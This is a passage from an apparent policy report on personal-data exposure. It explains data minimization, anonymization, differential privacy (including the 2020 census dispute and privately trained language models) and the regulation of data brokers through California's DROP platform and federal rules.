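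*Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian and colleagues, 2023) links the prompt to fewer complaints of financial fraud. The study compared US postcodes with more and fewer iPhone users before and after the prompt arrived. A 10 percent higher share of iPhone users was associated with about 3 percent fewer complaints. The comparison controls for lasting differences between neighborhoods, such as income, but it can't rule out that fraudsters changed their targets in 2021 for some other reason. The study is still better evidence than a count of trackers because it measures an outcome that matters to residents.

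The studies of the EU regulation measure its effect on data, not on harm. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company and found that, after the regulation, EU firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable US firms and did 15 percent less processing. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2020) found that an online travel firm could observe 12.5 percent fewer consumers once people had to opt in. The firm could track the remaining consumers for longer, probably because privacy-minded people who used to delete their cookies, and so kept appearing as new visitors, were no longer in the data.

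Storing a quarter less data does not necessarily reduce exposure by the same proportion. If firms mostly deleted old and duplicate files, a thief could still find nearly everyone's current address.

### Text and photos that people publish

Public posts need separate treatment because people publish them to be read. The owner can limit how fast strangers can copy them, what hidden data they contain and what their text reveals.

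Limits on scraping, the automated copying of pages or profiles, slow bulk collection. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), Gegenhuber and colleagues used the app's contact search to test which phone numbers had accounts. WhatsApp let them check more than 100 million numbers an hour, and they found 3.5 billion accounts, over half with a public profile photo. The company then tightened its limits. If each account could check only 1,000 numbers a day, finding 3.5 billion would take at least 3.5 million account-days. That would stop most people from collecting everyone's number, but it wouldn't stop a stalker from looking up a number they already have.

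The limit also came late. Scrapers had collected about 500 million phone numbers from Facebook by 2019, and Gegenhuber and colleagues found that nearly half of them were still active on WhatsApp.

Photos can carry hidden data such as the time and coordinates of the shot. In 2012 a magazine published a photo of the fugitive software founder John McAfee with the coordinates still in the file, which revealed that he was in Guatemala. Removing such metadata is free and keeps people from reading the location in the file, but an AI model can still work out the place from the picture itself, as the tests on outdoor photos showed.

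Text is harder to minimize because the identifying details are often the content. Commercial redaction tools remove names, numbers and addresses but leave the rest of the text. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin et al., 2025) tested a Microsoft tool on medical texts and found that it failed to protect 74 percent of the information. Anthropic's published interviews with scientists had the same weakness, and an agent could apparently still name some of the people in them.

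A language model can also rewrite a text to hide its writer's traits. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab et al., 2025) tests a method in which one model guesses those traits from the text, another rewrites whatever gave them away, and the cycle repeats. The rewritten texts protected writers better than an industry redaction tool did and remained more useful, and readers preferred them in a study with 50 people.

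The expected-matches formula explains why generalizing works. Suppose a writer in a country of 10 million mentions her city (1 resident in 20), her work as a hospital pharmacist (1 in 500) and her beehives (1 in 1,000). If these details are independent, about one person fits. A rewrite that mentions only her region (1 in 4), a job in health care (1 in 12) and an outdoor hobby (1 in 20) leaves about 10,000 people. But without mentioning the beehives, she can't ask other beekeepers for advice. A whistleblower has a worse problem, because the facts that identify her may be the ones she needs to publish.

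Rewriting posts can't remove earlier ones that archives have copied, and a single unedited post can undo the protection gained by rewriting many others. Pasting the original into a chatbot on a company's server also creates a new record, which the writer can avoid by using a model that runs on her own computer.

### What minimization costs

Researchers object that deleting data rules out studies nobody has thought of yet. A hospital that deletes records after treatment can't use them to look for a drug's side effects ten years later. EU law partly addresses this objection. Article 5 of the GDPR lets organizations reuse data and keep them longer for research and statistics, provided they add safeguards. Records kept this way can still be stolen or obtained by court order, which is a reason to store them separately and restrict access more tightly.

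Some public-health uses don't need a central store of data. The COVID-19 app for England and Wales kept a list of nearby phones on each device and warned people whose contacts tested positive. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant et al., 2021) estimated that about 16.5 million people used it regularly and that it prevented roughly 284,000 cases by one method and 594,000 by another. However, this design meant that health officials couldn't use the app to map who had infected whom.

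Banks worry about losing the payment histories they use to spot fraud. Maryland's law already preserves a company's ability to prevent or detect fraud, so a bank can keep records of its customers' usual payees and devices. But a broker might describe any collection as fraud prevention, so an assessor should ask which fraud decisions each data field has changed.

Good evidence supports the concern about large firms. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the EU regulation took effect, sites' use of outside technology firms fell 15 percent for EU visitors. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google or Facebook, and market concentration rose 17 percent. A company that owns the app, the browser and the ad exchange can also minimize what it shares while still collecting everything itself. For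 the town, that means fewer companies sell its data, but a thief could steal, or a court could demand, larger stores of it. Unlike a ban on sales, rules on collection such as Maryland's cover those stores.

Maryland's retailers had a more ordinary complaint, about mailing lists. A shop opening a new branch has traditionally bought a list of nearby households, none of which asked it to. The strict test covers only sensitive data, so it barely affects such a shop, but the looser test for other data may still make it harder to build a mailing list.

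Many firms also treat the rules as paperwork. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues checked the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that 11.8 percent met minimum legal requirements. The fall in outside suppliers that Johnson and colleagues measured had largely disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. This suggests minimization rules work where companies expect someone to check.

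### Finding the data that should be gone

In July 2025 hackers took about 72,000 images from an old storage system belonging to Tea, an app where women warn each other about men. About 13,000 were selfies and identity documents that users had sent to prove who they were. The company had promised in its privacy policy to delete such pictures after checking them.

A company can test whether its deletion process works by creating a fake customer record with an unusual name. It lets the record spread through its systems for a few weeks, then deletes it in the normal way. After the promised deletion period, staff search for the name in the live database, logs, analysts' spreadsheets, support tickets and a restored backup. Any match is a copy that survived deletion and could still be stolen. Users can also miss copies when they delete their own data. Google warns that deleting Timeline entries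 on one device doesn't delete them on another, so an old tablet may keep a trip that its owner erased from her phone.

Third-party code needs a different test, because the app's company may never hold the data that leaks. In August 2025 a California jury found Meta liable for using a component inside the period-tracking app Flo to record what women entered. A tester can install an app on a clean phone, record every server it contacts, and repeat the test after each update. A new, unexplained server is a warning sign, but a clean result is less conclusive, because the company can pass data on from its own servers and a test on the phone can't detect that.

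## Applying differential privacy

An organization may want to publish totals from the records it could not delete, or train a model on them. Exact totals can reveal information about one person. Suppose a clinic reports 41 patients from one street in March and 42 in April. A neighbor who knows that only one person moved to the street in April has probably learned that the newcomer is a patient.

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006 as a mathematical definition. Many techniques satisfy it, most of them by adding random noise to the result. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, explains that under differential privacy any outcome is about as likely whether or not you contribute your data.

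Formally, a method M is ε-differentially private if

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S]

for every possible S and for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data.

- **M** is the procedure that turns data into a result, such as "count the patients and add noise".
- **D and D′** are the same dataset with and without one person. Either can be the larger one, so the limit works in both directions.
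- **S** is any set of possible results, such as "a published count above 40".
- **P** is a probability, which comes entirely from the noise.
- **ε** (epsilon) is the privacy budget. One person's data can make a result at most e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0, the data have no effect on the result, which makes it perfectly private and useless.

The definition of differential privacy doesn't depend on what an attacker already knows, so the limit on what a noisy count reveals about any one person's record stays the same even if the attacker has every data broker's files and a much better model.

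### A noisy count

Suppose a clinic in the invented town treated 40 people for addiction last year and wants to publish the number. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the clinic adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The noise has density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|) at x, so small errors are more likely than large ones. With ε = 1, the scale is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the noise is within 3 of zero 95 percent of the time.

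An employer knows 39 of the patients and wonders whether a job applicant is the fortieth. The clinic adds noise to its patient count and publishes 41. The noise was 1 if the applicant is a patient and 2 if he isn't. Noise of 1 is e times as likely as noise of 2, so the result favors "patient" by a factor of about 2.7. No published number could favor either answer by more, and 39.5 would be equally likely in both cases.

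If the employer began by giving the applicant a 1 percent chance of being a patient, the odds were 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 2.7 gives a probability of at most about 2.7 percent. The same calculation for other budgets shows how quickly the protection disappears:

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 1% | Starting from 50% | 95% of noise falls within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | ±30 |
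| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | ±3 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88% | ±1.5 |
| 5 | 60% | 99.3% | ±0.6 |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | ±0.3 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | ±0.15 |

These are upper limits, and an attacker who doesn't know the other 39 patients will learn less. Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or below gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that the higher values do not always protect people.

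Budgets add up when an organization publishes several results from the same data. If the clinic released its count 20 times at ε = 1, with fresh noise each time, the total would be ε = 20, and the guarantee would be almost meaningless. The employer could average the 20 numbers, which would cut the noise to a standard deviation of about 0.3. In a typical run, his estimate for a real patient would rise from 1 percent to about 94 percent.

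The clinic can avoid this by setting a total privacy budget first and dividing it among the releases. But if 20 releases split a total of ε = 1 equally, the noise in each would have a standard deviation of 28, which is far too much for a count of 40. The clinic would do better to publish one noisy number and reuse it, because further calculations on a published number use no more of the privacy budget.

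### Noise added centrally or on each device

The clinic used the central form of differential privacy, in which an organization collects true records and adds noise to the total. In the local form, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so the organization cannot be sure of anyone's true answer. For example, an app might ask whether its user has visited the clinic, and the phone would send the true answer with 73 percent probability and the false one with 27 percent. Since 73/27 is about e, ε is about 1. A single answer is weak evidence about that person, but the organization can estimate the total because it knows the probability that an answer is false.

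Local noise makes estimates much less accurate. If all 78,000 adults in the town took part, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 268 people, compared with 1.4 in the central form. An estimate of 300 clinic visitors would be uncertain by about 525 either way. For 30,000 bus passengers, the same error is less than 2 percent. The local form therefore suits common behavior in large populations but is a poor way to count rare illnesses.

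The central form of differential privacy does not protect people from the organization holding the data, though buyers often assume it does. Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw records nullifies the guarantee.

Neither form works well for someone who needs directions. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012) points out that the ordinary definition would require a phone's report to look about the same wherever the phone was, so a map service could learn nothing useful from it. The paper proposes a definition that makes nearby locations hard to tell apart but lets distant ones look different.

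Adding random noise to a reported location helps protect a single request, but it does much less to protect places a person visits regularly. *Differentially Private Location Privacy in Practice* (2014) found that a service receiving these blurred locations could still infer most of the places that mattered to its users, such as homes and workplaces. If a phone adds fresh noise of about 500 meters to the same location every night, averaging the reports from 100 nights reduces the error to about 50 meters.

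### One trip or a whole history

The value of ε means little until we know what D and D′ differ by. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) distinguishes three common levels of protection for location counts: one visit, all of a person's visits in a day, and everything in the person's history. For location data, the choice of level often matters more than the value of ε, because people visit the same places repeatedly.

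A published dispute shows how far apart the levels can be. Google supplied trip counts from 300 million Google Maps users for a 2019 study of cities. For each week, it counted the people who had traveled from one map cell to another, added Laplace noise with ε = 0.66, and dropped counts below 100. According to the study, an attacker could become at most 16 percentage points more certain that someone was in the data, going from 50 to 66 percent.

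*On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice* (Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye, 2022) showed that this limit covered only a single trip. With three different trips in a week, the simulated attacker was right about 70 percent of the time. One of the three researchers had made 32 trips in a typical week, which would give the attacker 95.4 percent certainty. For someone making 70 trips a week, the budgets add up to ε = 46.2 a week, or about 2,400 over the year of data.

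In *Reply to* (2022), the original study's team, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues, agreed that the 16 percent figure did not hold for the whole dataset and that they should have been more specific. They also objected that the map cells covered about 1.3 square kilometers, which would merge some of the 32 trips, and that no real attacker knows everyone else's movements.

The second objection is a good one. An attacker who already knows 32 of a man's trips also gains little by confirming that he used Google Maps. A habit the attacker doesn't know about is more worrying. If a woman makes the same trip to a clinic every week, her visits over a year have a combined ε of 34, and the guarantee no longer limits what the data could reveal about them. In practice, dropping counts below 100 would hide her trip unless many other people made it too.

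In the movement reports it published during the COVID-19 pandemic, Google applied differential privacy to each person's data one day at a time. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) lists a daily ε of up to 1.76 for visits to public places, 0.44 for time at home and 0.44 for workplaces. With the combined daily ε of 2.64, an observer who thought there was a 1 percent chance that something was true of a person's day could raise that estimate to at most 12 percent after seeing the reports. If the person repeats the same routine for 30 days, the total ε is 79.

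Google also limited how much any one person could affect the results. If someone visited more than four combinations of place and category in a day, Google discarded the extra ones at random, separately for countries, regions and counties. This hardly affected accuracy, since 99 percent of American users averaged three or fewer a day at county level. The noise added to a county's count had a standard deviation of 6.4, which is about 0.1 percent of a count of 5,000 grocery shoppers. Google withheld results for fewer than 100 people or for areas smaller than 3 square kilometers, as well as percentage changes that the noise had made too unreliable.

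Protecting everything a person contributes is easier when the published fact rarely changes. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, reports that Microsoft published estimates of broadband coverage for about 32,000 US postcodes with ε = 0.2 for each user's entire contribution. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) strongly prefers protection at this level. It accepts protection of single actions as a "principled compromise" when the alternative is withholding important data or releasing them with weaker safeguards.

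The town's bus company could often get stronger protection by publishing a different statistic. Suppose it wants to protect each passenger's whole year of travel with ε = 1. If it publishes daily counts for every stop, and each passenger boards once a day, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 516. If it instead publishes the number of different passengers who used each stop during the year, and counts each person at no more than five stops, the standard deviation is 7. Planners lose the daily pattern but can still see which stops people use.

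### The US census

The US Census Bureau used the central form of differential privacy to protect 2020 census data. Federal law requires the Bureau to keep people anonymous in what it publishes, and officials said faster computers, voter lists and commercial data had made that harder. The Bureau had also simulated reconstruction attacks, which work backward from many published tables to individual records. Johnson and Bowen note in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the Bureau used these simulations to show that older protections were insufficient.

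In June 2021, the Bureau set ε for the data used to draw voting districts at 19.61, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. On the scale above, that is a very weak guarantee. The total covers many tables, from the whole country down to single blocks, so any one detail about a block uses only a small part of it, and someone who looks at one table learns much less than the total would allow. But reconstruction combines tables, so the formal limit on that attack is the total.

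The dispute over accuracy was mostly about small places. Noise of ±3 is negligible in a city of 100,000 but serious in a hamlet of 12. NIST slides list this as "Hazard #3" of the method because it can create or amplify bias against small groups.

A statistical agency can't report −2 residents, and correcting negative counts can add another error. If the agency changed them all to zero, an empty block with noise at ε = 1 would show half a resident on average, and 1,000 empty blocks would gain about 500 imaginary people. Because the Bureau published exact state totals, any such surplus would have to be subtracted from the counts of places where people live.

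Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR report, describes the dispute that followed. Early tests alarmed many users of the data, and Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the method. The case was eventually dropped, and states used the noisy figures to draw their districts. The Bureau had added no noise to the state totals that decide how many seats each state gets in Congress. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued to force the release of new census results. A court ruled that it was too late, but the group refiled, and that case, which challenges a different statistical technique, is continuing.

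The Trump administration then banned the method. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, states that noise "shall not be used for any statistical product" of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Under the order, the two agencies should publish coarser figures instead and withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers older methods such as swapping records between places, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The 2020 census results stay as they are. For the 2030 census, the Census Bureau plans to release trial data in mid-2027 and use public comments on them to choose its approach. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census.

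The Commerce Department says indiscriminate noise undermined confidence in its statistics, though it gave NPR no examples when asked. Its concern about trust is reasonable, since a mayor can't tell how much the noise has changed her town's figure. Coarse figures are easier to explain, and for a table with few columns they may protect people well enough.

Rounding, however, gives no guarantee. Suppose an agency rounds a count to the nearest five, and an attacker knows of 42 people who belong in it and wants to find out whether one more person does. The attacker learns for certain that she is included if the agency publishes 45, and that she isn't if it publishes 40. With 41 known people, the attacker would have learned nothing, because the published count would be 40 either way. An agency can't predict which case applies, because it doesn't know what attackers know.

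Without adding noise, the Bureau may have to publish much less data to protect privacy. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users told NPR that the Bureau might be unable to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, who led the move to differential privacy, expects most mapmakers to find coarsened redistricting data unusable. Jarosz and Abowd have both defended the methods the order bans, but Bureau officials also conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the department allowed no public comment and overrode its own statisticians.

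How much the ban increases people's exposure depends on how much the Bureau withholds. A fraudster hardly needs census tables, because brokers sell ages and incomes with names attached. The tables would matter more for facts that brokers often guess wrong. Hardy (2026) reports in *Counted* that the White House budget office is reviewing a citizenship question for 2030, and an exact count of noncitizens on a small block could help someone looking for immigrants to attack. Noise in published tables would not keep the government from misusing the original answers, which only confidentiality law and the people who enforce it can prevent.

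### A language model trained with differential privacy

Language models can memorize passages from their training text, including personal details, and repeat them to strangers. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) is a small model with a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Google trained it with differential privacy from the start. In each of 100,000 training steps, the software calculated a small change to the model from each of about 518,000 passages. It capped the size of each change so that no passage could have a large effect, then combined the changes and added noise.

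Google reports ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in ten billion, where δ is roughly the probability that the ε limit fails. Allowing this small chance of failure makes the total budget grow more slowly, which is essential over 100,000 steps.

The guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and many people appear in more than one. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times and treated each copy separately. For a secret in seven copies, ε could be as high as 14, and δ would also be larger. Someone with a long blog, or whose name appears on hundreds of pages, gets almost no formal protection.

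Even so, Google detected no memorization when it tested the model directly, although it had in every earlier Gemma model. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. This test would not detect facts that a model reveals in different words.

Differential privacy considerably reduced VaultGemma's quality. The table compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured the share of factual statements in each model's writing that were correct.

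| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions right | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions right | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Correct statements on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct statements on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google puts the loss at about five years of progress. Some of that gap comes from the older Gemma 2 training recipe that VaultGemma used. But the weakness in trivia is expected from differentially private training, which suppresses facts that appear in only one passage, whether they are private or just obscure.

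Some companies apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a finished model on new data. That can protect customers whose messages are in the new data, but it doesn't remove what the model has already memorized. Private training might reduce how often models name people using only what they learned in training, but it doesn't affect what an agent with a search engine can find online, such as a professor's staff page.

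### Checking a claim of differential privacy

A software vendor may promise that its product makes re-identification impossible, an example NIST gives of the claims its guidelines should help buyers examine. NIST published the final version in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*). The 2023 draft arranged the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the unit of protection at the top and data collection at the base. Each part depends on those beneath it. An assessor can turn them into questions:

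1. **What is the total ε, for whom, and over what period?** "ε = 1" is incomplete, and "ε = 1 per visit" may mean 52 a year for a weekly patient.
2. **Which groups are too small for the results to be useful?** The vendor should give the error for the smallest town or minority, as well as the average.
3. **Does the software do what the mathematics requires?** The draft recommends existing libraries, because homemade versions are easy to get wrong. A tester can run the software thousands of times on artificial data, with and without one invented person. If a result above some threshold appears in 60 percent of runs with the person and 5 percent without, the true ε is at least ln(60/5), or about 2.5. A claim of ε = 1 is then false. Passing such a test doesn't prove the claim, since another result might have revealed more.
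4. **Can customers ask their own questions?** If so, the system must keep track of the budget and stop answering once it has run out. It must also count customers who share their results as one attacker.
5. **Who can reach the raw records?** The list should include employees, contractors, courts and anyone who might steal a password. An attacker may also learn something from side channels, such as how long the system takes to answer.
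6. **Where else do the same records go?** A company that publishes noisy visitor counts and sells the underlying phone trails to a broker has protected nobody.

### How much it helps against targeting

Differential privacy makes it harder to identify someone from a statistic or a trained model, but few attackers in this report started from either. Adding noise to a published average does not protect the people on the contact list for sale in the invented town. A broker could add noise to the records it sells, but a customer who wants to reach one person at home needs the right address and would stop buying records that had it wrong.

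Differential privacy also can't protect data that a service needs in exact form. A phone company must know which number to connect, and a bank must know whom to pay, so adding noise would make their working records useless. Noise would make public posts useless too.

Differential privacy is most useful where it can replace a release of individual records. Town planners who buy phone trails to count shoppers need only the counts, so a supplier could give them noisy totals and keep the trails to itself. If the Australian transport authority had published noisy counts of trips instead of every card's journeys, researchers could not have used a politician's tweets to find his card. But the counts would not have helped researchers who needed to follow the same card over several trips.

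Even perfect protection for each person would leave groups exposed. Near and Darais stress that differential privacy permits any inference that someone could make without your data. Suppose 100 soldiers carry their phones to a disused factory where nobody normally goes, and a company publishes hourly phone counts with ε = 1. The count rises from about zero to about 100, give or take three. No one can tell from the count whether a particular soldier was there, but an enemy could still use it to target the factory with a missile. A militia could likewise use accurate statistics on religion to choose which street to target.

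## Regulating data brokers

The exposure of people on a broker's contact list depends on who may sell the list and to whom. Lawmakers have tried four kinds of rule, and each affects different ways of getting the data.

| Rule | Example | Route it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Registries in California, Vermont, Texas and Oregon | None, but residents and regulators learn who is selling | Everything |
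| Deletion on request | California's Delete Act | Purchase or theft of a broker's records about people who ask | Records of everyone who doesn't ask, and public records |
| Limits on buyers | Federal bans on sales to foreign adversaries | Purchase by buyers linked to certain countries | Domestic buyers, front companies and theft |
| Bans on data types | Maryland's ban on selling precise location | Purchase of that data about any resident | Theft, and court orders to the company that collected it |

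### One request to every registered broker

California's Delete Act (2023) is the fullest example of deletion on request. Before it took effect, residents had to contact each broker separately. *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that sending deletion requests to 322 brokers in late 2025 took about 25 hours. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send requests to every registered broker through a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The state privacy agency, CalPrivacy, says this takes less than 10 minutes (*DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?*, 2026).

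1. **The resident signs up.** She proves that she lives in California and enters her name, birth date, postcode, email address and phone number. She can add her phone's advertising ID and her car's identification number.
2. **The platform scrambles the details.** It turns them into codes called hashes, and the same detail always gives the same code. Brokers scramble their own records in the same way and look for matching codes, so the list doesn't hand them the details of people they have never heard of.
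3. **The broker deletes what matches.** Since August 1, 2026, every broker has had to download the list at least once every 45 days. It then has 45 days to delete the person's data, including anything it inferred about her, and report the result.
4. **The broker keeps watching for her.** If it later obtains new data about her, it must delete them too, and it may not sell them in the meantime.

The second step is a weak point for location data. A broker that files phones under advertising IDs can't find a resident who left the ID blank on their request, and many people don't know their phone has one. Shared details cause another problem. If a couple share a phone number and the broker can't tell which of them made the request, it must stop selling data about both but may keep their records.

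A broker that fails to delete people's data on request owes $200 per request per day, so ignoring 1,000 requests for 30 days would cost $6 million. By late November, more than 600,000 people had signed up to request deletion. A broker with data on 60,000 of them could owe $12 million for each day it ignored their requests.

The fines announced so far are much smaller because most were for failing to register, which carries a fine of $200 a day regardless of how many people the firm has on file. Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts them between $34,400 and $62,600. In September the agency fined a Virginia broker $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. Another firm, Background Alert, agreed to shut down through 2028, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's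 *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026). The Clearinghouse, which co-sponsored the law, expects brokers to comply because the deletion fines are so large, but that depends on whether the agency can prove that a broker kept data it should have deleted.

### The first results

Sign-ups doubled between June and November 2026. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) gives the June figures, its *DROP FAQ* (2026) gives the October figures, and Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026) gives the latest count.

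| 2026 | People signed up | Brokers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Over 300,000 | 581 |
| July 10 | Over 325,000 | Over 600 |
| Early October | Over 550,000 | Over 650 |
| November 24 | Over 600,000 | Over 660, by a mid-October count |

California has about 39.5 million people, so the July figure was 0.8 percent of the population and the November figure about 1.5 percent. If the invented town were in California and typical of the state, about 1,500 residents would have signed up. The contact list of 74,100 adults would shrink by 2 percent at most, which would make little difference to a fraudster. For an abuse survivor who has just moved, the same request could remove the record that shows her new address. The law therefore helps people with a particular reason to hide more than it helps the population as a whole, if those people hear about it.

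Of the people who had signed up by October, 99 percent had their information deleted by at least one broker and 70 percent by 100 or more. The agency describes these as results for the first three months, but it published them about nine weeks after processing began, when many requests were still pending. The November figure is an average of more than 200 deletions per user.

Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a blog published by a privacy-app company, points out that brokers report these numbers themselves. A broker can also truthfully report "record deleted" while keeping exempt data, data it collected directly from the person, and backup copies. If each deletion came from a different broker, 200 deletions would mean that about 30 percent of registered brokers deleted a record. The others found no match, claimed an exemption, stopped selling without deleting, or hadn't finished. The agency's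 headline figures don't separate these outcomes, so they don't show how often brokers denied requests. Tobin asks the agency to publish the count for each outcome.

According to Manatt, the agency had told its board it would review the first 90 days of processing. That period ended in late October. The agenda for the board's next meeting, on November 5 and 6, did not list the review (CalPrivacy's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026)).

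### Do brokers follow the rules?

The most cited figure on compliance is that only 9.2 percent of California's registered data brokers fully complied with the law's transparency requirements. It comes from *Privacy Without Remedy*, for which Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) read the privacy policies of all 522 brokers registered in 2025. Brokers had to post how many requests of five kinds they had received the year before, and a broker that left out even one kind did not count as fully compliant. Six weeks after the July 2025 deadline, 45 percent had posted none of these numbers.

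The figure therefore doesn't show that 91 percent of brokers ignore deletion requests. Brokers that posted numbers said they fulfilled over 80 percent of the deletion requests they received, though nobody has verified this. Gueorguieva and colleagues also compared the posted numbers with what the same firms gave the state. Of 457 brokers, only 27 reported the same figures in both places. The law sets no fine for failing to post the numbers, which probably explains much of the neglect.

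The same team then examined how 250 of the brokers handled requests. After weighting the sample to represent all 522, they estimated that 43 percent did not give consumers a way to use all six of their legal rights, although 88 percent accepted deletion requests. They also estimated that 37 percent asked for proof of identity where the law forbids it, and some brokers did both. One broker made people solve eight bot-screening puzzles in a row before they could opt out of having their data sold. DROP avoids these obstacles because residents don't use the brokers' own forms, and brokers may not contact them to verify a request. People in other states still have to use the forms. Publicity can help them. The Markup's *It’s easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026) reports that much of the website code that had made removal harder disappeared after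 journalists wrote about it.

Van Kempen and colleagues tested deletion more directly by sending brokers requests to delete data about a man they had invented. Of the 322 brokers they contacted, 97 told them the result of the request. The other brokers' silence doesn't prove that they would ignore a real person, since they had nothing to delete and some may have treated the form's confirmation page as their answer. About 2.5 percent of the brokers said they had deleted data about the invented man, and one confirmed the deletion and attached a sample of its records on real people. The official count of DROP deletions also relies on brokers' own statements that they deleted data.

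In September 2026 CalPrivacy also warned brokers that its staff had found incorrect information in their registrations. For example, seven of the 33 brokers described earlier that reported foreign sales later said those sales never happened. *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) says the fine is $200 for each day an error stays in the registry, even if it was an honest mistake.

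Independent auditors must examine each broker every three years starting in January 2028. The agency is taking comments on the audit rules until January 6, 2027. Auditors could check deletions better than residents can, because they could take a sample of people the broker says it deleted and look for them in its database.

### Federal limits on foreign buyers

Two federal rules restrict who may buy Americans' data. One, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, has been in force since June 2024. It bars brokers from supplying sensitive data about any American to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A company counts as controlled if it has its headquarters in one of those countries, or if people or firms from there own at least 20 percent of it. Sensitive data includes precise location, health information, private messages and membership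 in the armed forces. The FTC enforces the law and sent reminders to 13 brokers in February 2026.

The Justice Department's rule on bulk data took effect in April 2025, and the department held back on most civil enforcement until July of that year to give companies time to adapt. It applies to any US seller, not just brokers, and as issued it also covered Cuba and Venezuela. Most of its bans start at a minimum size:

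| Data | Ban applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or finances | 10,000 people |

Removing names doesn't exempt a dataset, so the rule still covers phone location histories linked to advertising IDs. The rule sets no minimum number of records for location data from listed government sites or for sensitive data that a seller markets as being about government staff, including soldiers.

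The Duke purchases of data on military personnel show which sales the two rules would stop. A broker could no longer lawfully sell a Chinese company the dataset with service members' health conditions. A plain list of names, home addresses and emails falls outside the Justice Department's definition of sensitive data, but the 2024 law should still cover it because the list reveals who is in the armed forces. A buyer in Singapore, where the Duke team's second identity appeared to be based, could still buy the health data if the contract barred resale to the listed countries, and spies could sign such a contract and ignore it. Both rules depend on sellers checking buyers well, and the brokers in the Duke study barely checked them.

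A broker that reports a Chinese customer to California's registry gives federal investigators a lead. The report doesn't prove a violation, because the customer may have bought data that neither rule covers.

Neither rule protects the invented town from an American fraudster. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule that would have protected the town better. It would have treated brokers that sell data on income, credit or debts as credit-reporting agencies, which may sell data only for purposes such as lending and hiring. It would also have restricted the names, addresses and Social Security numbers that credit bureaus pass on to other firms. Under the rule, no broker could lawfully have sold a fraudster the incomes and credit ratings that the inventory lists at about 2.5 cents a person. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

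### Federal action on location data

The FTC has no specific law on location brokers, so it investigates them one at a time under its general power against unfair and deceptive practices. Its orders against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla became final in January 2025. Gravy may no longer sell or use data showing visits to sensitive places such as clinics, churches and military sites, except for some national-security and law-enforcement purposes. The Mobilewalla order also bars the company from selling data that reveal where someone lives and from collecting data from advertising auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them.

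Those terms are strong, but they bind only the firms named and can't recover data that has already leaked. Hackers posted files stolen from Gravy in the same month its order became final.

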